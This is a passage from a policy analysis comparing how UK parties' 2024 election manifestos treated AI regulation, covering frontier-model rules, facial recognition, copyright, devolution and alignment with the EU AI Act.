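A week before polling day, CMS pointed out that the Conservatives had not said whether they would keep the sectoral approach or consider a law on AI. The party did not defend the approach, although regulators were applying it. It also did not repeat the case it had made in February for binding requirements on frontier developers.

The Conservative manifesto did not mention AI in its section on using "Brexit freedoms" to reform regulation. There, the party promised to keep removing EU laws and said it had already repealed or reformed more than 2,000. The section was an obvious place to defend the sectoral approach, since the EU's AI Act was due to come into force that August and the Conservatives could have said that Britain had avoided a law of that kind.

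If the Conservatives had won, a later bill on frontier AI developers would have had no manifesto pledge behind it, so the Salisbury convention would not have protected it in the Lords.

Officials had been working on such a law only two months earlier. City AM's *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models like ChatGPT* cited an April report in the Financial Times that developers of the most advanced models might have to share their algorithms with the government and prove they had carried out safety tests. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) expected the legislation to cover large language models rather than the applications that use them, and noted speculation that ministers would make the existing voluntary safety assessments compulsory. Kyle was proposing much the same for Labour.

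These reports relied on unnamed sources, and the plans were at an early stage. According to the Bloomberg report in The Star, no bill was imminent, and the government would probably not even begin a consultation until France hosted an AI conference in late 2024 or early 2025. Asked about the plans, Sunak's spokesman, Dave Pares, said that Britain was not in a "rush", but that all countries "would eventually need to introduce some form of AI legislation".

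Even this was a change of tone. On 22 March the government had repeated to the Lords its warning against "legislating too soon", according to Shoosmiths' *AI regulation*.

### Why the party said nothing

One possible explanation is that the Conservatives were running on their record and saw no need to restate policies that would continue. Sunak told voters in his foreword that "we must stick with the plan", and much of the technology policy fits that message. But the party hardly used its record on AI. In the foreword to the February response, the UK government had boasted of hosting the world's first AI Safety Summit and of being the first government to publish an assessment of the risks of advanced AI. The manifesto mentioned a summit on farming and another on investment in Northern Ireland, but not the AI summit at Bletchley or the AI Safety Institute.

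The campaign explains more. The manifesto begins with 24 headline commitments. The first three are tax cuts, three more concern migration and asylum, and none concerns AI. The Conservatives were far behind in the polls and had good reason to concentrate on what they thought would win votes. This explains why AI got little attention, but not why the manifesto left out AI regulation entirely. It had room for minor commitments, such as a promise that industry would go on paying to remove chewing gum from the streets, so it could have included a sentence on frontier AI.

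They may also have wanted to keep their message about AI optimistic. In February Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin", as Computer Weekly reported. She also said one of the biggest risks was that people would become too scared of AI to adopt it. A minister who believed that might not want to put new controls on AI companies in an election manifesto, particularly one that promised to reduce the burden of regulation.

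The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the Conservatives preferred to wait. Ministers and Sunak's spokesman said in the spring that they did not want to legislate yet, and Viscount Camrose repeated this in the Lords on 10 May. However, a manifesto covers up to five years. If every country would "eventually" need a law, Britain might well have needed one before 2029, and the party could have promised to consult on it without setting a date.

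The most likely explanation is that ministers had not yet agreed on a policy. Their officials were still exploring options in April, and the consultation was months away when Sunak called an early election. The party's treatment of copyright fits this explanation. Sunak's office had not decided whether to consult on copyright either, and the manifesto offered creators a principle without a mechanism for putting it into practice.

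The Conservatives do not seem to have turned against binding rules, or they would probably have attacked Labour for proposing them. Kyle had been promising such rules in public since November 2023. In their manifesto, the Conservatives criticised Labour's plans on tax, trade unions, energy and railways, and vowed never to introduce its "French-style union rules", but they did not criticise its plan to regulate AI companies.

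## The Liberal Democrats and the Greens: general rules for AI and international standards

The Liberal Democrats and the Greens wanted rules for AI in general, whereas Labour had promised rules for a handful of developers. Both parties wanted Britain to agree its approach with other countries. Their passages on AI mostly concern bias, privacy, surveillance and work, and don't mention frontier models or the AI Safety Institute.

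Neither party expected to form a government. In July the Liberal Democrats won 72 of the 650 seats in the Commons and the Greens won four. The Greens worded many of their pledges as things that "elected Greens will push for". The two parties' pledges mattered mainly as a guide to what their MPs and peers might demand if a government introduced an AI bill.

### The Liberal Democrats' framework for AI

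In their chapter on business and jobs, the Liberal Democrats said they would make Britain a world leader in "ethical, inclusive new technology", including AI. Their main promise was a "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework". They described it in a little over 50 words, which gave it the following aims:

- to promote innovation while giving certainty to people who use, develop or invest in AI
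- to establish transparency and accountability for AI systems in the public sector
- to make AI and the handling of personal data accurate, open and free of bias, while respecting "the privacy of innocent people"

"Cross-sectoral" could mean a single law that applies in every industry, like the EU's AI Act, or a shared set of principles that each regulator applies in its own field, like the Conservatives' five. CMS thought it unclear whether the Liberal Democrats meant to build on the 2023 white paper or start again.

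The rest of the manifesto suggests the more modest reading. When the Liberal Democrats wanted a new law, they usually said so. They promised a Clean Air Act and a "legally binding regulatory framework" for biometric surveillance, but they left out "legally binding" when they wrote about AI. They also proposed several new public bodies, including an Online Crime Agency and an Air Quality Agency, but no AI regulator. A party planning a general AI Act would probably have mentioned the Act or the body that would enforce it. "Well-resourced" was perhaps a criticism of the £10 million that ministers had given regulators, though the party named no sum of its own.

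In the public sector, for example, a government department might use software to decide which benefit claims to check for fraud. Transparency would mean telling the public that the software exists and roughly how it works. Accountability would mean that a named official answers for its mistakes and that claimants can challenge them. The Conservative government had said in February that it would require departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, so the Liberal Democrats' promise on transparency was partly to continue existing policy.

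The phrase "innocent people" is odd in a passage about business, because data protection law covers everyone. It makes most sense applied to police databases and surveillance, where the party made much more specific promises.

The Liberal Democrats also pledged to raise the Digital Services Tax on social media firms and other large technology companies from 2% to 6%, and to spend the proceeds on mental health staff in schools. Google and Meta, which both develop AI, would have paid more, but the tax applies to their revenue from services such as search and social media, regardless of how powerful or risky their AI models are.

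### Facial recognition and citizens' assemblies

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the operator is looking for. The Liberal Democrats promised to immediately halt its use by the police and private companies, including shops that scan their customers for known thieves.

The party repeated the promise in a passage on racial equality, where it argued that the technology is most likely to misidentify black people and women, but this time it left out the word "live". Police forces also search their databases for faces from recorded footage. The first version of the pledge would not have affected those searches, but the second might have stopped them.

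A "halt" could be temporary. The binding framework for "all forms of biometric surveillance" (identifying people by their faces or other physical features) would presumably have set out whether and when the police could use such systems again. The Conservatives, by contrast, had promised the police more of this technology.

In their chapter on political reform, the Liberal Democrats promised national and local citizens' assemblies on the greatest challenges facing the country, such as the climate emergency and "the use of artificial intelligence and algorithms by the state". In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members of the public by lot so that the group roughly matches the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence over several meetings and make recommendations. Six Commons committees had commissioned a 108-member assembly on climate change in 2020.

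An assembly might suit this subject. Whether a council should use software to predict which children are at risk of neglect depends partly on technical facts about error rates, but also on how much intrusion families should accept and which mistakes are worse. Experts have no special authority on those judgments. But assemblies only advise, and the Liberal Democrats did not promise that ministers or councils would act on the recommendations, or even reply to them.

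Tucker (2024), a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, compared the manifestos in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* and credited the Liberal Democrats with being the only party to involve citizens in deciding whether and how society adopts AI. That overstates the pledge, which covers only AI used by the state. An assembly set up on those terms would not have considered what OpenAI or Google should be allowed to release.

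### The Trade and Technology Council and common standards

The Liberal Democrats said they would negotiate Britain's participation in the Trade and Technology Council with the United States and the EU, so that Britain could play "a leading role in global AI regulation". They also said they would work with other countries on common standards for AI risk and impact assessment, testing, monitoring and audit.

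The EU and the US set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 as a forum for their ministers. Officials did most of the work in groups between the ministers' meetings. On AI, the two sides had published a joint roadmap on managing risk and a shared list of definitions. In April 2024 they also announced a dialogue between the EU's new AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute.

The council could not make law, its statements did not bind either side, and it had no power over companies. While the council was meeting, the EU wrote its AI Act and the United States relied instead on voluntary commitments and President Biden's executive order. A seat on the council would have let British officials hear about such plans early and argue for changes, but not block or amend them.

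Britain also had no clear way to join the council, which had two members and no procedure for admitting a third. Both members would have had to agree to expand it, and the Liberal Democrats did not explain why either member would.

Britain already took part in these discussions in 2024. It belonged to the G7, which had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after the council had begun work on a similar code. AISI had also signed an agreement with its American counterpart on testing models. Joining the council would have added a regular three-way meeting with the two largest regulators in the West, which would have been useful but far from a leading role.

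The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which the Liberal Democrats wanted the UK to join, held its sixth and apparently last meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, two months before their manifesto came out. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration dealt with the EU mainly through tariff negotiations. The Liberal Democrats could see this risk when they wrote the manifesto, since its defence chapter warned of "the spectre of Donald Trump returning to power".

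The proposal for common standards did not depend on the council and has aged better. The four activities the party listed would cover a system's whole life. A developer would assess the system's risks and test it before release, monitor it afterwards, and let an auditor check the work. If several countries accepted the same tests, a company could run them once, and a small regulator could rely on results from other countries.

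For the most powerful models, though, agreed standards hardly existed in 2024. Researchers at AISI and elsewhere were still working out how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A standard also binds a company only when a law or contract requires the company to meet it, and the Liberal Democrats did not say that British law would require this.

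The party also promised to support international treaties on "the principles and limits of the use of technology in modern warfare". Such treaties could have affected AI, for example by covering weapons that choose their own targets, though the party did not mention such weapons.

### The Greens' precautionary approach

The Green Party's *Manifesto for a Fairer, Greener Country* (2024) has six sentences on AI, under the heading "Digital rights" in the chapter on art, sport and culture. They make up about 145 of the manifesto's roughly 19,000 words. The total is from *Wmatrix corpus analysis of UK General Election Manifestos* (2024) by UCREL, Lancaster University's language researchers.

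Many voters would not have seen even that much, because the AI text appears only in the long PDF of the manifesto. *Our 2024 General Election Manifesto* (Sef_C, 2024), on the website of the party's Chorley branch, lists easy-read, short and long versions as well as an online one. The short version, *Real Hope. Real Change* (Green Party, 2024), does not mention AI, and CMS found nothing on it in the website version either. The versions differed on other subjects too. For example, the website made a stronger claim about energy bills than the PDF did (Full Fact, *Green Party 2024 manifesto*, 2024). Leaving AI out of the shorter texts suggests that the party did not expect it to win votes.

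In the long version, the Greens said AI had "enormous potential for good, when well regulated", and promised a "precautionary regulatory approach to the harms and risk of AI". This means regulating a possible harm before there is full proof that it will occur. The idea is familiar from environmental policy, where damage can become permanent before there is proof.

The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger forms. In the weaker form, a government may act on incomplete evidence, for instance by ordering extra tests. In the stronger form, a company has to show that its product is safe before anyone can use it. The Greens did not say which they meant for AI, but their manifesto applied the stronger form to pesticides. They would approve only those that passed rigorous tests and "demonstrably don't harm bees, butterflies and other wildlife".

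Either form would have been a clear departure from the policy of Conservative ministers, who had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait rather than to act. The usual objection to precaution is that delaying a dangerous product may also delay a useful one, such as a tool that finds cancers earlier. The Greens recognised that AI could bring benefits and wanted "equitable access" to those that were socially and environmentally responsible, but did not discuss how a regulator should weigh a possible harm against a benefit that might be lost.

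They also promised to align Britain's approach with "our neighbours in Europe, UNESCO and global efforts". Computing's *Green Party manifesto* reported the first phrase as "the EU", while Computer Weekly wrote of "other European countries". The most obvious reading is the EU's AI Act, since EU governments had given it final approval three weeks before the manifesto came out. The phrase could also cover the Council of Europe, a separate human rights body to which Britain belongs, which had adopted a convention on AI in the same month the Act was approved. The convention is much less detailed than the Act and leaves governments considerable choice over how to deal with private companies.

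Aligning with UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, would have changed little. Its members, including Britain, had already adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The recommendation is addressed to governments and is not binding.

### Workers, creators and the police

The Green Party promised to deal with any bias, discrimination, equality, liberty or privacy issues arising from AI. These cover most of the harms campaigners had raised, but the party did not propose a rule for any of them. It was a little more specific about work, promising to ensure that "workers' rights and interests are respected" when AI significantly changes working conditions. CMS compared five parties and noted that none of the others had made this promise.

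The Greens' chapter on employment contains a firmer version, though it does not mention AI. Every worker would have a right to see their data and to appeal against management decisions. This promise comes in a paragraph about companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, where software hands out jobs and can suspend a driver's account. Companies of this kind that repeatedly broke data protection, employment or tax law would lose their licence to operate, a stronger penalty than either party proposed for AI developers.

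On copyright, the Greens promised to "insist on the protection" of the intellectual property of artists, writers, musicians and other creators, and to ensure that AI did not "erode the value of human creativity". They sounded firmer than the other parties but did not choose between licences and an opt-out. The Liberal Democrats said only that they favoured "modern and flexible" copyright and licensing rules, which could please either side.

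The Greens' promise to creators was also hard to reconcile with their promise to follow the EU. EU law lets companies copy published work for text and data mining, even for profit, unless the rights holder has opted out. British law allowed such copying without permission only for non-commercial research. On this point, full alignment with the EU would have weakened the protection the Greens said they would insist on.

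In its chapter on policing, the Green Party wanted officers to give up routine stop and search. It also called for an end "to the use of facial recognition software". Computing reported this as ending the police's "routine" use of the software, but the Greens applied "routine" only to stop and search. They would have ended all police use of facial recognition, including searches of recorded footage. Their pledge went further than the Liberal Democrats' on the technology but did not extend to private companies. Both parties would have been stricter with the police on live scanning than the AI Act, which lets officers use it in some serious cases, such as a search for a missing person.

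Tucker recommended the Greens to voters worried about AI's effect on the environment, but said that no party proposed concrete measures to address it. That is true of what the parties wrote about AI, but the Greens' carbon tax, starting at £120 a tonne, would have raised the price of gas-generated electricity for all users, including data centres.

### Which party wanted to align with Europe?

Commentators disagreed about whether only the Greens wanted to follow Europe. CMS wrote that, of the five manifestos, only the Greens' discussed aligning the UK's approach with Europe's. Tucker told readers to vote for either the Greens or the Liberal Democrats if they wanted Britain to regulate AI "within EU and international frameworks".

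On AI policy itself, the texts support CMS. The Liberal Democrats promised to join a council with the EU and the United States and to agree standards with "international partners". The United States had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so a standard that both could accept might not have followed the EU's approach. The Liberal Democrats also wanted Britain to help lead global regulation, which is different from adopting rules that others have written.

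Tucker's case is stronger in the chapter on foreign policy, where the Liberal Democrats set out four stages for repairing relations with Europe. In the last stage they would seek to join the single market, and EU membership remained their longer-term objective. Non-EU countries in the single market, such as Norway, generally have to adopt its rules on goods and services, and the EU intended these to include the AI Act. The Liberal Democrats' European policy would therefore probably have brought the Act to Britain eventually, but three other stages came first, and the party did not mention AI in any of them.

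Only the Greens proposed alignment with Europe as a policy on AI. They also wanted to rejoin the EU, starting with the customs union, but their promise on AI did not depend on rejoining. Britain could have copied European rules from outside the EU, though it would have had no vote on them.

### What a frontier developer would have had to do

Suppose one of these parties had won and put its AI policy into law within a year. In autumn 2025, an American company releases a new model in Britain that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company's first customers include an NHS hospital trust and a recruitment agency.

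Under the Liberal Democrats, the developer might have had no new duties before release. The party set no threshold and did not ask developers to notify the government, test their models or share the results. If the party had secured common international standards and then made them compulsory, the developer would have had to assess the model's risks, test it and submit to an audit, but both steps were uncertain.

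Most of the new duties would have begun once customers were using the model. The hospital trust would have had to be open about what it was using the model for and answer for the consequences. It would probably have asked the developer for information about training and testing, and made providing it a term of the contract. The recruitment agency would have had to make sure its use of the model was unbiased. The requirement that the use of personal data and AI be "accurate" might also have applied to the developer. Language models sometimes invent facts about real people, and no developer had found a way to stop this completely, so a regulator that took "accurate" literally could have objected to every language model on the market.

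The Greens' rules would have reached the developer directly if "our neighbours in Europe" meant the AI Act. Under the Act's provisions for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, the company would have had to:

- keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of what it trained the model on
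- test the model for dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce systemic risks, because it was above the threshold
- report serious incidents and protect the model against theft

The best practical argument for alignment is that a company already selling the model in the EU would have been doing all this anyway, so a British copy of the rules would have required little extra from it.

The precautionary approach might have required much more than the AI Act, which does not make a developer obtain permission before releasing a general-purpose model. If the Greens had treated models as they proposed to treat pesticides, a company would have had to show that its model was safe before any British customer could use it. Tests that find no dangerous ability don't prove that a model lacks one, because a different prompt or a new tool may bring out something the testers missed. Applied strictly, this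 standard would have kept every frontier model out of Britain. A Green minister would have had to accept a lower level of proof, and the manifesto doesn't indicate what that would have been.

Both parties would also have needed a body to examine the evidence. The EU gave that job to its AI Office, which has no authority in Britain. AISI had tested such models, but neither party proposed giving it the power to demand access to them.

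## The SNP, Reform UK and the smaller parties: short pledges and none

The Scottish National Party and Reform UK wrote the shortest manifestos of the larger parties. UCREL counted 7,776 words in the SNP's and 6,701 in Reform UK's, each about a third the length of Labour's or less. The SNP's had 34 words on AI and Reform UK's had none. Some smaller parties wrote more about AI. The Ulster Unionist Party, which had no MPs when Sunak called the election, gave it a chapter of over 500 words.

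### The SNP's demand

The SNP's *A Future Made in Scotland* has only one sentence on AI, the last item in a list of economic demands. The party wanted the government to "prioritise research and investment in Artificial Intelligence" and to realise AI's full potential in public services "in a way that is open, ethical and transparent".

The list opens with the words "SNP MPs will demand the UK Government", so the sentence is a demand on ministers in London rather than a promise of what the SNP will do. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of the 2024 SNP manifesto* (2024) and Holyrood, a magazine on Scottish politics, both wrongly present it as the SNP's own plan. Holyrood found the party "vaguer" than others on how it would use technology to transform the NHS. But the SNP was already running Scotland's NHS from Edinburgh, and the MPs it was trying to elect would have had no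 say in that.

It is less clear what the SNP wanted UK ministers to do about "our public services", because the Scottish Government runs most of those in Scotland. The SNP probably wanted money, at least partly. The UK's research councils fund universities in all four nations, so a decision in London to prioritise AI would benefit Scottish laboratories directly. Scotland's budget also rises when UK ministers spend more on comparable services in England. The SNP estimated that an extra £10 billion for the English NHS would bring Scotland £1 billion. At that rate, if the Conservatives' £3.4 billion for NHS technology was all new money, it might have brought Scotland about £340 million, which the Scottish Government could have spent on something other than AI.

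The SNP named no sum or project for AI. It did not mention the supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, although this was the kind of investment it was asking for.

### Which AI powers Scotland has

Under the Scotland Act 1998, the Scottish Parliament can legislate on anything that the Act does not reserve to Westminster. AI is not on the list of reserved matters, so the Scottish Parliament's power to pass a law on AI depends mainly on the law's purpose. The main subjects divide roughly as follows:

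- Westminster controls data protection, intellectual property, product safety, internet services, competition and national security, along with most employment and equality law.
- The Scottish Parliament controls health, social care, education, policing, the courts and local government.

A law requiring developers to test a frontier model before release would almost certainly be a matter for Westminster, because it would concern product safety, internet services or national security. The Scottish Parliament could require hospitals to publish a list of the AI tools they use, or tell councils not to use software in decisions about children at risk. In 2020 it legislated on a related subject by creating a Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who wrote a statutory code for the police on fingerprints, DNA and images of faces.

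Labour's promised rules for a handful of developers would therefore have applied in Scotland, probably without needing the Scottish Parliament's consent. A general AI law that also covered hospitals, schools and the police would have been more awkward, because these are devolved matters and by convention Westminster does not normally legislate on them unless the Scottish Parliament agrees. The SNP complained that Westminster had overridden that parliament's views 12 times since Brexit.

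In its manifesto, the SNP asked for many more powers, including over tax, migration, energy, broadcasting and employment rights, but it did not ask for control of AI. Power over employment rights would have mattered most for AI, since it would have let the Scottish Parliament set rules for employers who use software to monitor or dismiss staff.

The Scottish Government's AI strategy, which SNP ministers published in March 2021, reflects the same division of powers. They wanted Scotland to lead in AI that was "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive", and the strategy dealt mostly with public trust, skills and adoption. Scottish ministers could decide how a health board used an AI model but not how a company trained one. They later set up a public register where public bodies describe the AI systems they use, which puts "open" and "transparent" into practice. In 2024 the SNP asked UK ministers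 to apply much the same standard.

### Did the SNP call for regulation?

The SNP's text contains no request for a law, a regulator or a duty on any company. Tucker nevertheless wrote that the party was in line with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens "in their call for regulation", though his own summary of its pledges doesn't list any of these measures either. He added the SNP in a comment below his article because the party had published its manifesto too late for the original comparison.

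He may have been thinking of "open, ethical and transparent", but that is a standard for public services, and a government could meet it with guidance and a register. When the SNP wanted technology companies regulated, it said so explicitly, calling for full enforcement of the Online Safety Act and for ministers to strengthen the law promptly when necessary, so that "tech firms cannot escape their responsibilities" for what appears on their platforms. It also wanted the UK to do more against disinformation, but did not connect this with AI.

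The SNP wanted Scotland to rejoin the European Union as an independent country. The EU's AI Act would then have been binding on any developer selling a model in Scotland. The party argued for membership on the grounds of trade, free movement and funding, and did not mention the Act.

### Reform UK's contract

Reform UK called its manifesto a contract. A version labelled "Working Draft" was circulating by 7 March 2024, when Lock (2024) sent the party comments on it from a libertarian perspective, in *Some thoughts on Reform UK's "Our Contract with You"*. CMS and the National Federation of Builders, the latter in PoliticsHome's *Reform announces a 'Contract' with the voter*, described the election version as a working draft too, which the party would finalise later in the year.

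But the party campaigned on it as a finished programme. Full Fact's *Fact checking Reform UK's election 'contract'* (2024) called it "essentially, the party's manifesto", and at least one copy with Nigel Farage's name under the foreword has no draft label. In *Our Contract with You*, Reform UK told voters that the core pledges were what its MPs would "fight hard for if elected".

The contract does not mention AI. Its draft status might explain a missing detail, but it is a weak explanation for omitting the whole subject, because the party had at least three months to revise the text and included electric pulse fishing and a public holiday on St George's Day.

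Reform UK's closest passage is in its proposal for a British Bill of Rights, which Open Rights Group's *General Election 2024 manifesto analysis* (2024) lists under digital and human rights. The party wrote that "our data and privacy must be protected", that surveillance of the public "must be limited", and that those doing the monitoring must be "held to account". The preceding sentence is about Covid lockdowns, so the party seems to have been thinking mainly of the state. It proposed no limit on any particular technology, and elsewhere it wanted the police to "use better technology", which could easily include facial recognition.

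Other parts of the contract would have weakened existing protections against surveillance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, won on three grounds: the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights, data protection law, and the duty on public bodies to consider equality. Reform UK planned to leave the Convention and replace the Equality Act within its first 100 days. It would also have scrapped all remaining EU regulations, and Britain's data protection rules came largely from the EU. The Bill of Rights was to come "thereafter", and until Parliament passed it, someone like Bridges might have had much less law to rely on.

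Repealing EU rules could have affected AI more widely. Drake (2024), in *Privacy in the next Parliament… what should you watch for?*, observed that only Reform UK was still offering wholesale reform of data protection. The existing data protection rules restricted decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, such as on a loan or job application. They were among the few general legal limits on automated decisions in Britain, and Reform UK did not say what would replace them.

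Reform UK promised an inquiry into the harms of social media, smartphones with restricted apps for children and a review of the Online Safety Act. It wrote nothing about AI and may have had no policy on it, though its general hostility to "red tape" might suggest that it would have opposed new duties on AI companies. It won five seats in July. Before the Scottish Parliament election of 2026, FutureScot, a technology news site, asked the main parties for their technology pledges, and Reform was the only one that did not reply.

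### Northern Ireland's parties

Northern Ireland has 18 seats at Westminster and its own party system. According to ITV News' *Northern Ireland's parties set out stall for votes in 2024 General Election* (2024), Alliance stood in all 18 seats, the Ulster Unionists in 17, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) in 16 and Sinn Féin in 14.

The AI chapter of the Ulster Unionist Party's *Making Northern Ireland Work* (2024) defines AI and explains machine learning, then lists benefits in medicine, farming and cybersecurity, and risks that include job losses, bias and threats to privacy. The last risks it lists are "existential risks associated with the development of superintelligent A.I. systems" (systems far more capable than people), which it says require "robust governance frameworks" to keep AI in line with human values. None of the six larger parties raised this danger in its manifesto.

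The Ulster Unionists made five commitments on AI:

- more public and private investment in research
- training for workers
- ethical and regulatory frameworks for both the development and the use of AI
- incentives for businesses to adopt it
- international cooperation on governance and standards

The third would have covered developers as well as users, but the party based it on "transparency, accountability, and fairness", which address bias and secrecy more than the risk of a system escaping human control. The party, which won one seat, proposed no tests, thresholds or regulator.

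The DUP's manifesto, *Speaking Up for Northern Ireland* (2024), launched on 24 June, had a short section on AI, which Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2024) picked out. The party welcomed AI's potential for communities and growth but said that it "carries significant risk". It would oppose any plan to let AI developers use music, literature and art "without permission or payment". That was clearer than anything the Conservatives or Greens wrote on copyright, because it seems to rule out an opt-out. The DUP also wanted "more robust, but proportionate" regulation of data and emerging technologies to deal with abuse, deepfakes and attempts to undermine democracy through misinformation and disinformation.

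Tucker, whose comparison did not include the Alliance Party, wrote that the DUP was the only party to discuss the dangers AI can pose to democracy. In the executive summary of *Leading Change for Everyone* (2024), Alliance demands "better regulation of AI and social media", including a watchdog for children's safety online. Gent's *Manifesto Review* (2024), a survey of the parties' policies on AI and work, reports that Alliance also described AI as a force for good or danger that affects democracy, work, the arts, the economy and people's safety. Gent adds that the party had little faith in the industry's ability to regulate itself.

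The DUP and Alliance both connected AI with democracy and wanted regulation, but neither set out what a developer would have to do. The DUP was more specific about how AI might damage democracy, naming deepfakes and disinformation.

Sinn Féin's ten-page manifesto did not mention AI, according to Gent. The party's MPs do not take their seats at Westminster, so they would not have voted on an AI bill.

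### Plaid Cymru and the Workers Party

Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, did not mention AI in its 16,639-word manifesto, which was more than twice as long as the SNP's. Gent found this surprising, because AI had been a major focus of a 2019 report for the Welsh Government and Welsh trade unions had raised concerns about it earlier in 2024. But the 2019 report was for a Labour-led government, so it is weak evidence of what Plaid Cymru was likely to promise.

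The Workers Party of Britain (2024), led by George Galloway, said it would watch AI "with great attention" but that it was "too early to have a specific policy". The party proposed a national debate on the risks and benefits, followed by policies to make AI products work "wholly in the interests of the working classes". Gent adds that it wanted AI under "sufficient community control". The party did not explain who would exercise that control or how. This was its first general election. It stood 152 candidates, according to BBC News' *Workers Party makes pay and housing manifesto pledges*, and won no seats.

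## How each party read the risk from the most powerful models

Of the six larger parties, only Labour singled out the most powerful AI models in its manifesto, and it did not explain what made them dangerous. The other five wrote about AI in general or did not mention it. No party named a body to enforce rules on AI companies, although the police and courts would have dealt with the deepfake offences that Labour and the Conservatives promised.

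The table covers only the manifestos. Labour and the Conservatives had said a good deal more elsewhere.

| Party | Singles out the most powerful models? | Who would have duties? | Harms linked to AI | Legally binding? | Enforcer | International route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Yes | Developers; anyone who makes sexually explicit deepfakes | Sexually explicit deepfakes | Yes | None named | None for AI |
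| Conservatives | No | Anyone who makes sexualised deepfakes | Sexualised deepfakes; creators going unpaid | Only the deepfake offence | None named | A claim to lead global work on AI safety, with no next step |
| Liberal Democrats | No | Mainly users, especially public bodies and the police | Bias, inaccuracy, loss of privacy, mistaken identification | Yes for biometric surveillance, unclear for the rest | None named | Join the EU-US Trade and Technology Council; agree common standards |
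| Greens | No | The police and probably employers; developers too if Britain copied the EU's AI Act | Bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and liberty, harm to workers and creators, unspecified "future risks" | Unclear, apart from ending police facial recognition | None named | Align with Europe, UNESCO and "global efforts" |
| SNP | No | Public services | None | No | None named | None for AI |
| Reform UK | No | Nobody | None | No | None named | None for AI |

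Labour's row needs a qualification because the party also promised to implement in full its plan for employment rights, a separate document that dealt with AI at work. According to Withers' *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, the plan covered surveillance technology, spyware and discrimination by algorithms. Employers would at least have had to consult unions or staff representatives, with a view to agreement, before introducing surveillance technology.

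### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

None of the six parties mentioned in its manifesto either of the two dangers that dominate the debate about the most powerful models. The first is that someone could use a model to do enormous damage, for example to help make a biological weapon. The second is that a model could act against its developers' wishes in ways people could not stop.

The British government had already acknowledged both. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, it and the other signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". In a speech the week before, Sunak had said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. Less than eight months later, in the foreword he signed for the Conservative Party manifesto, he left AI out of his list of the challenges of the next decade, which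 were foreign conflicts, illegal migration, global economic shocks and people who wanted to divide society.

The Green Party came closest to mentioning catastrophic risk when it called for "a coordinated response to future risks of AI". The phrase could cover a catastrophe, but it could equally mean job losses or more convincing fraud. The Labour Party's chapter on national security listed terrorism, hostile states, cyber-attacks and misinformation. AI could make all of these worse, but the chapter did not connect any of them to AI.

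Withers quote the Liberal Democrats as recognising AI as "one of the most significant challenges we face", which can make the party seem more alarmed than it was. The phrase seems to come from the party's promise of citizens' assemblies, which was about the state's use of AI, not the models that companies like OpenAI were building.

The Ulster Unionists' passage on superintelligent systems shows that the subject could go into a British manifesto.

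### What the wording supports

Labour promised a law for frontier developers in about 15 words. The promise shows that it saw these companies as a separate problem for regulators. A law for a handful of companies would have made little sense if the main worry had been bias or sexual deepfakes, because small, cheap systems can also discriminate and people can make deepfakes with freely available image tools. Labour must have thought that something about the largest models justified special treatment, but the only harm it named was sexual deepfakes.

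Several worries would fit what Labour wrote, and each would lead to a different law:

- If Labour feared misuse, it would want developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.
- If it feared that one fault could spread to thousands of businesses, as Conservative ministers had argued in February, it would want developers to give those businesses better information.
- If it feared the power of a few foreign companies, it would want something closer to competition law.

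Peter Kyle's statements outside the manifesto, especially his warning about terrorists, suggest that Labour was worried about misuse. A voter who read only the manifesto could not have known which risk Labour meant.

In their manifesto, the Conservatives presented AI safety first as an achievement, saying Britain was "already leading" the world's work on it, and later as a field of research that would benefit from new computing clusters. They did not explain why they treated safety as a research problem, though there was a respectable argument for doing so, since Parliament cannot usefully require a test that does not exist. Readers could easily have concluded that the government had AI safety under control.

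The Liberal Democrats and the Greens wrote mostly about harms people were already experiencing. Software that wrongly flags a benefit claimant for fraud does the same harm whatever the size of the model behind it. General rules suit such harms, so it is unsurprising that neither party set a threshold for powerful models.

The Liberal Democrats also saw AI as part of an older concern with privacy and state power. Ropes & Gray's *UK General Election 2024 Party Manifesto Comparison* (2024) lists their other digital promises, including a Digital Bill of Rights, an end to the bulk collection of communications data, and a right for patients to opt out of sharing their records. A party with these priorities would naturally see AI first as a new means of surveillance.

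The Greens' position allowed for the possibility of catastrophic risk more than those of the other five parties, because the Greens favoured precaution and wanted countries to prepare together for risks that had not yet appeared. But the specific harms they named were to equality, privacy, creators and workers.

Another Green promise could have affected AI developers more than anything in that passage. The party wanted to amend the Companies Act 2006 so that directors had to prioritise the well-being of "all living entities", including future generations. Taken literally, this would have bound the directors of Google DeepMind's British company when they decided whether to release a model. The Greens did not connect the promise with AI and were probably thinking of pollution.

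The SNP's sentence on AI suggests only that the party cared how public services used the technology and wanted more investment in it. The party gave no view on the most powerful models, and Reform UK wrote nothing from which to infer one.

### How far these inferences hold

All of this assumes that a manifesto reveals what a party thinks, but parties write manifestos to win votes and have limited space. By UCREL's count, Labour's manifesto had 23,809 words, and its promise on frontier developers took up well under a thousandth of them, which is too little space for any party to explain the risks of advanced AI.

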